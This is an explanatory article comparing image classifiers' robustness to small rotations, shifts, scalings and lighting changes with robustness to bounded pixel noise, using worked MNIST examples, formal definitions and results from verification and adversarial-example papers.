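# Robustness of image classifiers to small rotations, shifts, scalings and lighting changes, compared with robustness to pixel noise

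## What does it mean for a classification to survive small changes to an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of road sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. A classifier is robust to a change in an image if it assigns the same label before and after the change. Most research on robustness deals with pixel noise, where each pixel may become slightly lighter or darker independently of the others. Less research deals with changes to the whole picture, such as rotating it by a few degrees, shifting it to one side, resizing it or changing the lighting.

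Cameras constantly produce changes that affect the whole image. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, argued that an autonomous vehicle should still identify an object when the camera's angle or position, the lighting, or the distance to the object changes, at least within modest limits. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, studied the same problem in networks that detect the runway during aircraft landing.

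### Pixels, scores and margins

A computer stores a greyscale image as a rectangular array of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such arrays. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset researchers have used for decades to test classifiers, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.

The classifier computes a score for every class from the image's pixel values and assigns the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the assigned class minus the highest score of any other class. If a digit gets 4.1 for "3", 3.6 for "8" and less for everything else, the label is "3" and the margin is 0.5. Changing the image changes the scores, so the classification is robust if the original class keeps the highest score under every permitted change. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten,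 Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem as finding the smallest lead that the original class has over each rival, anywhere in the permitted set of images, and checking that it is above zero.

### Moving the pixels

An affine transformation moves each point (x, y) of the image to a new place (x′, y′) by a matrix and a shift:

x′ = a₁₁x + a₁₂y + tₓ

y′ = a₂₁x + a₂₂y + t_y

The four numbers a₁₁ to a₂₂ form the matrix, and tₓ and t_y are the shift. Familiar operations are special cases.

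| Transformation | a₁₁ | a₁₂ | a₂₁ | a₂₂ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (tₓ, t_y) |
| Scaling by a factor σ | σ | 0 | 0 | σ | none |
| Rotation by an angle θ | cos θ | −sin θ | sin θ | cos θ | none |
| Horizontal shearing by m | 1 | m | 0 | 1 | none |

A factor σ above 1 enlarges the picture and a factor below 1 shrinks it. The rotation in the table turns the picture about the point (0, 0). A program can turn it about its centre, as Cohen and colleagues do, by subtracting the centre's coordinates, rotating, and adding the coordinates back.

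The equations give the new position of each point, but an image has values only on a grid. Moving every old pixel to its new position would leave holes. If the image doubled in width and height, for example, the old pixels would fill only a quarter of the new ones. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, a manual page for a widely used image-processing library, explains that software instead goes through the pixels of the new image, computes the coordinates of a "donor" in the original for each one, and copies the value there. This requires the transformation to have an inverse, as all those in the table do (scaling as long as σ is not zero).

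The donor coordinates are seldom whole numbers. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow a single pixel of a handwritten digit through a rotation of 45 degrees. The pixel at (5, 1) maps back to (2√2, 3√2), about (2.83, 4.24), a spot that lies between four pixels of the original. Some rule has to turn the four values into one, and this rule is the interpolation. The simplest rule takes the value of the nearest pixel. The most common one, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four:

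value at (u, v) = sum over the four surrounding pixels of [pixel value × (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance)]

with distances in units of one pixel, so that a closer pixel counts for more. For the rotated digit the result is about 0.30.

Sometimes a pixel in the transformed image corresponds to a point outside the original frame. If a picture moves two pixels to the right, for example, the original has no values for the two leftmost columns, so they must be filled with padding. The documentation for *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, a resampling function in the popular neural-network library PyTorch, lists three padding options: zeros (black), the value at the border, or a reflection of the picture at its edge.

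### Changing the light

A photometric transformation changes each pixel's value from p to αp + β without moving the pixel. The factor α sets the contrast by scaling the differences between light and dark pixels, shrinking them when α is below 1 and enlarging them when it is above 1. The term β makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. The result can fall outside the interval from 0 to 1 that stored images allow. Clipping fixes this by replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, but it loses detail. With α = 1.1 and β = 0.05, for example, all pixels above about 0.864 become the same pure white. Balunović and colleagues and Batten and colleagues write the formula as αξ + β, where ξ is the interpolated value, without a clipping step. If that formula is taken literally, the network can receive values that no camera image would contain.

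One pixel is enough to see all the steps together. Suppose that in some row the second pixel has the value 0.2 and the third has 0.6, and that the picture moves half a pixel to the right. The new third pixel maps back to position 2.5, halfway between the two. Each lies at a horizontal distance of 0.5 and so has weight 0.5. The shift has no vertical part, so pixels in the neighbouring rows have weight zero. The interpolated value is

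0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

With α = 1.1 and β = 0.05 the photometric step then gives

1.1 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.49,

which needs no clipping. Had the two pixels been 0.9 and 1.0, the interpolated value would have been 0.95, the photometric step would have given 1.095, and clipping would have cut this to 1.

### Two definitions

Kouvaros and Lomuscio gave the property for whole-picture changes its name and a precise form. Let T be a transformation, let d stand for a setting of its parameters (an angle, a pair of shifts, a value for α and one for β), and let D be the parameter range, the set of settings under consideration. A classifier is *locally transformationally robust* for an image x and a transformation T with range D if

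label(T_d(x)) = label(x) for all d in D.

They state the definition for convolutional networks, the most common type of neural network in computer vision at the time, but it doesn't depend on the type of network.

The property for pixel noise looks much the same. A classifier has *pixel-level (L-infinity) local robustness* for an image x and a limit ε if

label(x′) = label(x) for all images x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

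The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The definitions of robustness to pixel noise and to transformations such as rotation differ only in the set of images that must keep the same label. Noise can change each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels independently, whereas in a rotation one number, the angle, determines them all. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proposed a separate property for transformations because, in their view, a pixel limit loose enough to allow ordinary transformations would also allow images that people can tell apart.

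A classification is robust to rotation over a given range only if it holds for all angles in that range, so an error at one angle is enough to refute robustness. Testing every tenth of a degree and finding no error does not establish robustness, because the range contains infinitely many angles.

Both definitions compare the new label with the old label, not with the correct one, so a classifier that calls every picture a "3" is perfectly robust under both. Researchers usually guard against this by starting from images that the classifier gets right. Cohen and colleagues include this safeguard in their problem statement, which requires the true class to stay ahead of the others.

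### One image or all images

The word "local" in both names means that the property concerns a single image. Kouvaros and Lomuscio mention a global version, which would not depend on the image, but leave it undefined because their method handles only local cases. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, defines global versions for pixel changes. One of them requires the network to give similar outputs for every pair of inputs that are close together.

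Global robustness is too strict a requirement if it means that any two similar images must get the same label. Suppose a picture of a cat is blended into a picture of a dog of the same size in ten equal steps. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no step changes a pixel by more than 0.1. A classifier that was globally robust for ε = 0.1 would keep its label at every step and so give the cat and the dog the same label. Similarly, a classifier that kept its label under every 10-degree rotation would give a "6" and a "9" the same label, because eighteen such rotations turn one into the other. The usual solution is to check local robustness for each image in a test set and report the share of images that pass.

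### What the definition leaves open

A claim that a classifier is robust to rotation is incomplete unless it states the range of angles. Robustness over a wider range is a stronger property, because a classifier that is robust for all angles up to 10 degrees is also robust for all angles up to 5, while the reverse need not hold. Some ranges make no sense as requirements. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of a photometric transformation that turns every pixel black, leaving nothing to classify.

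The choice of interpolation rule matters as much, though it gets less attention. In the half-pixel shift above, the bilinear rule gave 0.4. The nearest-pixel rule would have given 0.2 or 0.6, depending on how it breaks ties, so the classifier would have received a different image. Under the nearest-pixel rule, an interval of angles yields only finitely many distinct images, because each new pixel copies one of finitely many old ones. Under the bilinear rule, pixel values vary continuously with the angle, so no finite list of cases can cover every image.

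Bilinear interpolation also blurs the image, so shifting an image and then shifting it back does not restore the original. For example, shifting a single white pixel on a black row half a pixel to the right turns it into two grey pixels of 0.5. Shifting the result half a pixel back gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A proof that the shifted image keeps its label under all further shifts of up to half a pixel therefore does not cover the original image.

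Padding alone can determine whether a classification survives. Black fill is harmless around an MNIST digit, which already sits on a black background. In a photograph of a street, it adds a black wedge to each corner as the picture rotates, and a classifier might react to the wedges even if it would have tolerated the rotation. Authors do not always state which padding they use. The interpolation formula of Cohen and colleagues gives zero for any point more than one pixel outside the frame, so it amounts to black padding.

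The order of the steps also matters. Inside the frame, a program can change the lighting before or after bilinear interpolation and get the same result, because the interpolation weights add up to 1 and averaging therefore leaves β unchanged. The results differ in areas padded with black, which take the value β instead of 0 if the lighting changes last, as in the formula of Balunović and colleagues. Clipping can also make the two orders give different results. Two teams that both report robustness to 10-degree rotations with a little extra brightness may therefore have tested different images.

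### Where the idea came from

Researchers wanted classifiers that ignore small movements long before the 2018 definition. In the early 1990s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories working on handwritten digit recognition noticed that comparing images pixel by pixel is misleading. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker show a "9" that is closer, by the sum of squared pixel differences, to a stored "4" than to another "9" that differs only in tilt and thickness. They pictured an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. As the image rotates or shifts, the point traces a curve, which bends sharply because a pixel can switch back and forth between black and white. When a "3" moves upward, for example, a pixel at its top middle switches three times.

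Distances between such curves are hard to compute, so Simard and colleagues replaced each curve with the straight line that touches it at the original image, or with a plane when there are several transformations. They called the distance between these lines or planes the tangent distance. On 2,007 test digits from US mail envelopes, a classifier that picked the nearest stored example made 2.6% errors with the tangent distance and 5.9% with the ordinary distance. The line approximates the curve well only near the original image, which suited their purpose because they did not want a "6" to match a "9". They called their distance "locally invariant", meaning that it ignores small transformations. This use of "local" differs from the one in the definitions above.

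Simard, Victorri and colleagues used the same tangent directions to train a neural network. If the right answer should not change as the digit rotates, the slope of the network's output in the direction of rotation should be zero, and training can penalise any other slope. But a zero slope at one image constrains the output only very close to that image, so it does not guarantee that the output stays the same under a rotation of 10 degrees.

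Two decades later, attention had shifted from building invariance into classifiers to measuring how much of it a trained classifier had. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined a classifier's invariance at an image as the size of the smallest transformation that changes the label. Rotations are measured in degrees and shifts in pixels, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The pixel difference between the original and transformed images isn't a good measure of size either, because once a shape has moved clear of its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the difference. Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the small pixel changes along a path of intermediate images, and use the length of the shortest such path as the transformation's size. They average the invariance over many images to get a global score, so a classifier can score high even if very small transformations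 change its label on some images.

*Manitest* searches a grid of transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9 degrees for rotations, and fills the area outside the frame with zeros. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) continues this work and measures robustness in two ways. The worst-case measure is the size of the smallest transformation that fools the classifier, and the random-case measure is the size at which randomly drawn transformations fool it half the time. The two sizes can differ greatly, since a classifier may fail on only a few transformations.

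Kouvaros and Lomuscio credit Seshia and colleagues with suggesting that a formal specification should mention image transformations. Seshia and colleagues used the term "semantic invariance" for a property in which the designer sorts all possible inputs into groups and requires the network to give the same answer for every input in a group. A network that detects cars, for example, should give the same answer when the car appears elsewhere in the picture or at another size. They listed this among other properties and proposed no way to check it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio narrowed it to one image and a stated range of transformations, and gave a method for checking it.

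### Proving, measuring and training

A method for proving robustness is *sound* if it never declares a non-robust case robust, and *complete* if it always settles the case, given enough time. Many methods are sound but not complete. They compute a lower limit on the margin, which can be below the true margin. Batten and colleagues point out that when this limit is negative, the case stays undecided, because the classifier may be fragile or the limit may be too low.

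Two measures summarise a classifier's robustness on a test set. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of images it classifies correctly under every transformation tried. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a sound method has proved the classification correct over the entire parameter range. For the same images and range, the true share of images classified correctly throughout that range lies between the two, because testing can miss errors and the proof method can fail to verify some robust images.

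Papers differ in which images they count when they report a robustness percentage. Balunović and colleagues count only the images that the network classifies correctly without any transformation. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report an ordinary accuracy of 71.2% and certify 87.8% of the correctly classified images, or roughly 63% of all images.

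*Adversarial training* is meant to raise such figures by training the network on the perturbed inputs that an attack (a search for harmful changes) finds most damaging to the current model. For pixel changes, Seshia and colleagues describe this as adjusting the network to reduce the largest error that any permitted change to an image can cause, averaged over the training images. The same method works for rotations or lighting if the search runs over angles or over α and β instead of individual pixels.

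## Why does a limit on pixel change not describe a small rotation, shift or brightness change?

A classifier that keeps its label under all changes of up to ε per pixel also keeps it under any transformation that leaves each pixel within ε of its original value. This guarantee covers small lighting changes but very few rotations or shifts, because moving a sharp edge by a small fraction of a pixel already exceeds the limits in common use. Raising ε enough to allow a shift of half a pixel would force the classifier to give pictures of different things the same label.

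### A cube and a curve

Simard and colleagues represented each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. In this space, the images whose pixels all lie within ε of the original fill a cube centred on it, called the L-infinity ball. The cube has sides of length 2ε and is cut off where a pixel would fall below 0 or rise above 1. For an MNIST digit, it has 784 dimensions, while the rotated versions of the digit form only a curve. If the digit can also move sideways and up or down, its versions form a three-dimensional surface. Brightness and contrast changes without clipping produce a flat two-dimensional patch, since each resulting image is α times the original plus β times an all-white image.

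The more dimensions a set of image changes has, the harder it is to search thoroughly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) looked for harmful combinations of rotation and shift by trying 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. Trying just two values for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, a number with 237 digits.

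Nearly all points in the cube lie off the curve, so no rotation produces them. They look like the original image with static added. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough cube may contain all the transformed images but loses the constraint tying the pixels to one another. A proof method that uses the cube must also rule out errors on all the extra images, so it often fails to confirm robustness that the classifier has. Later methods instead compute bounds that follow the curve closely.

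### How far a small movement takes the image

Suppose a row of pixels moves to the right by t pixels, where t is at most 1. Under bilinear interpolation the new value of pixel i is

(1 − t)·xᵢ + t·xᵢ₋₁,

so the pixel changes by t·(xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ). The largest pixel change in the image is therefore t times the largest difference between two horizontal neighbours. At a full-contrast edge, where black meets white, that difference is 1 and the largest pixel change is simply t.

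Work on CIFAR-10 commonly sets ε to 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the scale of ordinary image files. A full-contrast edge reaches this limit after a shift of 0.031 pixel. If the sharpest edge in the picture has a quarter of full contrast, the picture can shift about an eighth of a pixel before reaching the limit. Under the nearest-pixel rule, a shift of 0.4 pixel changes nothing, but a shift of 0.6 pixel changes the pixels along a full-contrast edge by 1.

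Rotating an image by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(θ/2). The midpoint of each side is 14 pixels from the centre in an MNIST image and 112 pixels from it in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

| | 14 pixels from the centre | 112 pixels from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Movement under a 1-degree rotation | 0.24 pixel | 1.95 pixels |
| Movement under a 10-degree rotation | 2.44 pixels | 19.5 pixels |
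| Angle that moves the point 0.031 pixel | 0.13 degrees | 0.016 degrees |

If a full-contrast edge lies across the direction of movement, the last row gives roughly the angle at which the rotated image leaves the cube for ε = 8/255. Nobody could see such a small rotation. The mismatch is worse in larger images, because the same angle moves the outer pixels further.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) report the pixel changes in two pictures, of a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted. Each 32-by-32-pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers. In both cases the transformation changed at least 3,010 of them, and at least one by 0.87 or more. A person still sees a dog and a horse, but a neural network labelled the pictures "cat" and "truck".

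### What happens if ε grows

A larger ε would bring these images into the cube. For a half-pixel shift of a full-contrast edge, ε must be 0.5. But at ε = 0.5 the cube around any image contains the uniform grey image, whose pixels all equal 0.5, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of that grey. A classifier with pixel-level robustness at ε = 0.5 for both a picture of a "3" and a picture of an "8" would have to label the grey image both "3" and "8", which is impossible. So at ε = 0.5 a classifier can be robust on every image of a test set only if it gives them all the same label.

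The argument also works for smaller limits. If two images are no more than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them lies in both cubes, so a classifier that gives the two images different labels cannot be robust at both. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, include a similar condition in their theory, that images with different labels should lie at least 2ε apart. No two images are more than 1 apart, so this condition cannot be met once ε exceeds 0.5. Covering a one-pixel shift of a full-contrast edge requires ε = 1, and at that limit the cube contains every possible image.

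### One classifier that separates the two properties

A row of four pixels is enough to prove that neither kind of robustness implies the other. Suppose the image is (0, 1, 0, 0), with a white pixel in second place, and the classifier labels an image A if x₂ − x₃ is above zero and B otherwise. It labels this image A because x₂ − x₃ = 1.

Noise of at most 0.4 leaves x₂ at 0.6 or more and x₃ at 0.4 or less. The difference x₂ − x₃ stays at 0.2 or above, so the classifier has pixel-level robustness at ε = 0.4. Shifting the row one pixel to the right gives (0, 0, 1, 0), where the difference is −1 and the label is B. Robustness to pixel noise therefore does not imply robustness to a shift. For a fractional shift t, the row becomes (0, 1 − t, t, 0) and the difference becomes 1 − 2t, so the label does not change until t reaches 0.5. The noise guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.4 pixel, as the formula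 for moving edges predicts, but no larger ones.

A classifier can also be robust to a transformation without being robust to pixel noise. Brightening the same row by β, with clipping, leaves the white pixel at 1 and raises the others to β, so the difference is 1 − β. This is at least 0.4 for every β from 0 to 0.6, so the classifier is locally transformationally robust over this range. But it lacks pixel-level robustness at ε = 0.6, because the row (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0) changes no pixel by more than 0.6 and its difference of −0.2 gives the label B. Noise can lower x₂ while raising x₃, which clipped brightening cannot do because it leaves x₂ at 1.

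Without clipping, the gap can be arbitrarily large, because brightening adds β to both x₂ and x₃ and leaves their difference at exactly 1. A stricter classifier that gives the label A only if the difference exceeds 0.99 still gives A under any amount of brightening, but noise of 0.005 can change the label.

### Small lighting changes do fit

A photometric transformation changes a pixel of value p by

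(αp + β) − p = (α − 1)p + β.

As p goes from 0 to 1, this amount runs in a straight line from β to α − 1 + β. No pixel can change by more than the larger of the two in absolute value. The transformed image therefore lies in the cube whenever

|β| ≤ ε and |α − 1 + β| ≤ ε.

Clipping cannot increase the change to a pixel, because the original value already lies between 0 and 1. If the program does not clip and the image contains both a pure black and a pure white pixel, the two conditions are also necessary.

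A classifier that is robust to all pixel changes of up to ε is also robust to any lighting change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows a brightness shift β of up to 0.031 either way, or a contrast factor α between 0.969 and 1.031. If brightness rises while contrast falls, α can go down to about 0.937. At ε = 0.3, a limit researchers often use for MNIST, the permitted changes are large. For instance, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3 turn black into 0.3 and white into 0.7, which leaves the digit badly washed out.

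Some of the lighting ranges in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's experiments fit into moderate cubes, although they wrote that earlier notions of robustness cannot capture theirs. The narrowest range, with contrast between 0.99 and 1.01 and added brightness between 0.01 and 0.03, needs only ε = 0.04. A wider one, with contrast between 0.9 and 1.1 and brightness between 0.01 and 0.07, needs 0.17. Their widest range can brighten black pixels by as much as 0.7, and a cube large enough to hold it also contains the grey image. A later schematic by Durand and colleagues, who include Kouvaros and Lomuscio, places changes of brightness and hue inside the cube, and rotation and translation outside it.

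Covering a lighting change in this way still requires more robustness than the change itself does. The lighting changes form a two-dimensional patch, but a classifier with pixel-level robustness must keep its label on the whole cube around that patch. A classifier may withstand every lighting change and still fail elsewhere in the cube, as the one in the four-pixel example did.

### The distances 17.16 and 16.02

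To support their claim, Kouvaros and Lomuscio compared an MNIST digit with a brightened copy and with a copy covered in random noise. They reported "L∞-norm" distances of 17.16 for the brightened copy and 16.02 for the noisy one. A cube large enough to contain the brightened copy, which should clearly keep its label, would then also contain the noisy one, whose correct label is less clear.

The numbers cannot be largest pixel differences on a scale from 0 to 1, because no such difference can exceed 1. They would be possible on a scale from 0 to 255, but a digit stays legible under noise of 16 steps out of 255. The brightness settings in the experiments, from 0.01 to 0.7, also suggest a scale from 0 to 1.

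A likely explanation is that Kouvaros and Lomuscio computed the infinity norm of a matrix, though they do not say so. This norm is the largest sum of absolute differences in any row, so it can reach 28 for a 28 by 28 array. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns this value when a user requests the infinity norm of a two-dimensional array. But the straight-line distance can also reach 28, the square root of 784, so the figures do not show which of the two they used.

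If the reported distances are row sums, adding β to every pixel of an all-black row gives 28β, so a total of 17.16 means β is about 0.61. This is also the largest pixel change in the brightened digit. In the noisy digit, the average change in the most affected row is 0.57. Random noise varies from pixel to pixel, so its largest single change is probably above 0.61. In that case, the noisy image is further from the original than the brightened one in true L-infinity distance, and the comparison no longer supports Kouvaros and Lomuscio's point.

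Their argument still holds without the example. A cube with ε = 0.61 contains the uniform grey image, which shows no digit. So the claim that the limit must become unreasonably large is true for strong brightening and for shifts of half a pixel at sharp edges, but not for mild lighting changes.

### Distance and what people see

The usual reason for limiting pixel change is that people do not notice small changes, so a classifier should not react to them. L-infinity distance belongs to a family called Lp distances, which also includes L2, the straight-line distance, and L0, which counts how many values differ. These distances compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, so they all rate a shifted picture as far from the original.

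Sharif and colleagues tested for the opposite error, whether images close in Lp distance can look different to people. They recruited 399 people online and asked them to choose the best of ten labels for each of 25 images. In the L-infinity part, one group saw original CIFAR-10 images, and two other groups saw altered versions within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the originals. Both sets of alterations fooled a neural network, but the researchers designed one to preserve the images' structure and the other to destroy it. People chose the right label for 91% of the originals, 79% of the images altered to preserve structure and 36% of those altered to destroy it.

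The same limit of 0.1 thus allowed both pictures that most people recognised and pictures that most did not. The contrast was larger for L0, which counts the pixels changed. When a member of the team edited digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, people's accuracy fell from 95% to 3%. Their accuracy was 97% on digits altered by an automatic attack that changed slightly more pixels. However, a limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits may prevent such confusion.

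Other tests on people reached similar conclusions. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of altered images and concluded that Lp distances do not correlate with human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) covers every p from zero to infinity and finds that none fits human perception. It also surveys 32 papers, 27 of which used these distances in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and the rest offered no evidence for the choice.

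Finding a better distance has proved difficult. The structural similarity index, a formula that compares local patterns of light and dark and gives 1 for identical images, also changes sharply when an image moves. Sharif and colleagues report a value of only 0.36 for the slightly transformed horse, but 0.95 for two portraits that differ by a face swap between Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. Learned distances, which compare a neural network's internal responses to the two images, look more promising. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one such distance correlates at 0.94 with people's perception of altered images. The 2019 study had found that distances based on neural networks do not fit perception, so the 2020 result may depend on the network and the images. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also shows that changes too small for people to notice can reverse which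 images a learned distance rates as more alike.

Constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard as solving the classification problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this as a lemma in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by picking the nearest example. Local transformational robustness avoids this difficulty because it needs only a formula for each transformation, not a general measure of likeness, but it does not cover changes for which nobody has written a formula. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, makes the way of measuring change an explicit part of the definition of robustness.

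### Robust where the label ought to change

Besides missing harmless movements, large limits can require a classifier to keep its label after the picture has become a picture of something else. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained for Lp robustness show it more than ordinary ones.

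Tramèr and colleagues tested on MNIST whether changes within a pixel limit ε can make people see a different digit. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for an image of a different digit that closely matched the original after a small rotation or shift. The program then used that image to alter the original within the limit, and people labelled the results. At ε = 0.4, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 images. A member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and 88% of these received a new label.

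The team tested the altered digits on a network proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under all pixel changes up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same, and for these images the label should have changed.

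A simple classifier shows how such robustness can arise, although the network in the experiment need not work this way. Take a digit made only of black (0) and white (1) pixels. After noise of up to 0.4, every black pixel is still at most 0.4 and every white pixel at least 0.6. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original image, so this noise cannot change its answer. But someone can dim part of a stroke to 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4. A person may now read a different digit, while rounding restores the old stroke and deletes the new one. Rounding also does not protect against shifts, because it changes nothing in a digit that has moved by one whole pixel.

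Adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on these images. Among the program's examples at ε = 0.3 that people had relabelled, an ordinary network's labels matched theirs on 33%, and those of a network trained against noise of that size matched on none, though the sample was small. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large noise still did worse than the ordinary network. Robustness to both kinds of change also became harder to achieve as ε grew. The two requirements can contradict each other. If a slightly rotated "3" lies within 0.4 of a "5", a classifier must label it "3" to be robust to rotation and "5" to be robust to pixel changes of that size.

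The evidence is weaker for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained strongly robust networks. They cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and a change of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, but both changes exceed 8/255. On MNIST, by contrast, training with ε below 0.1 already made networks more prone to the fault.

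### Why researchers still certify robustness to pixel noise

Mangal and colleagues agree that the rotated versions of an image do not form an Lp ball, but they still defend certifying Lp robustness as a minimum requirement for systems where security matters. If two images look identical to people, a classifier that labels them differently is relying on something irrelevant to the task. This argument is hard to dispute when ε is small, and none of the distance calculations contradict it.

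They also argue that methods developed for pixel noise help with other changes, because researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and then limit the angle. That is a good reason to keep the mathematical tools, but a limit on pixel change still does not describe a rotation. Limiting the angle to 10 degrees gives a one-dimensional interval, and the rotated images still lie on a curve that leaves the pixel cube almost at once. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that Lp robustness can improve other kinds of robustness. Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, found robustness to pixel noise and robustness to movement "largely orthogonal" when they measured networks trained against noise.

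Users expect a classifier's certified accuracy to be a lower limit on its accuracy under any pixel changes up to ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is, assuming that the true label of each image also stays the same throughout its cube. Separation between the images in a dataset does not guarantee this, because the cube contains many images that no dataset includes. The assumption is plausible for photographs at ε = 8/255, but the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand violate it at ε = 0.4.

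## How often do small transformations change a classifier's answer?

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that moving photographs by one pixel in a random direction changed the labels that five standard classifiers gave to 2% to 6% of them. With the most harmful one-pixel shift for each photograph, the range was 6% to 15%. Larger movements do much more damage. In an older experiment, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image reduced a standard network's accuracy on photographs from 76% to 31%.

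Accuracy under a random transformation estimates how well a classifier will do when nobody is trying to make it fail. Worst-case accuracy is closer to local transformational robustness, which fails if even one angle in the range changes the classifier's answer. The same number of errors lowers worst-case accuracy more when they are spread over many images than when they are concentrated in a few. Suppose a classifier gets each of 100 images wrong at 5% of the angles in a range. Its accuracy at a random angle is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. If it instead gets five images wrong at every angle and the other 95 right at every angle, both figures are 95%.

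### Rotations of up to 30 degrees

Engstrom and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy in 2017. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and two versions of ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and filled the resulting gaps with black pixels. To find the worst case, they tried the 775 combinations of angle and shift described earlier.

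| | No change | One random transformation | Worst of 10 random ones | Worst of 775 on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Thirty degrees is not a small rotation, although the paper describes it as one. It moves the midpoint of each side of a 224-pixel photograph by 58 pixels. The table therefore doesn't show how a camera tilt of one or two degrees affects accuracy. The grid is also coarse, with angles 2 degrees apart, so the worst-case accuracy over the whole range may be lower than the figures in the last column, but not higher.

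The third column shows that some ImageNet pictures fail often while others withstand nearly every transformation in the range. If a random transformation fooled every picture with the same probability, accuracy over ten independent tries would be 0.634¹⁰, or about 1%, but the measured figure is 48%. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this uneven distribution by counting the harmful grid points for each image. Most images had few, but about one in ten correctly classified MNIST digits failed on at least a fifth of the grid.

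Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did. On ImageNet, accuracy was 60% under the worst shift alone and 45% under the worst rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 66% and 25%.

The effect of rotation also depends on what the picture shows. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, rotated ImageNet pictures through large angles and plotted the average score of each class. The score for oranges hardly changed. For objects with mirror symmetry, the score dropped and then recovered at 180 degrees. They concluded that a classifier keeps its answer until the transformation passes a threshold, which varies with the class and the type of transformation. This pattern holds for averages over many pictures but is less regular for single pictures.

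### Why following the slope misses most failures

Gradient search is the usual way to find harmful pixel noise. It computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct class. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeats. The same procedure can search over the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, because bilinear interpolation lets the loss vary continuously with all three.

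Engstrom and colleagues ran this search for 200 steps per image, and it did badly. It lowered ImageNet accuracy to 63.1%, while the grid lowered it to 31.4% and a single random transformation lowered it to 63.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after the search was 62.7%, slightly higher than after one random transformation. The search clearly beat one random transformation only on MNIST, where trying ten random transformations worked better still.

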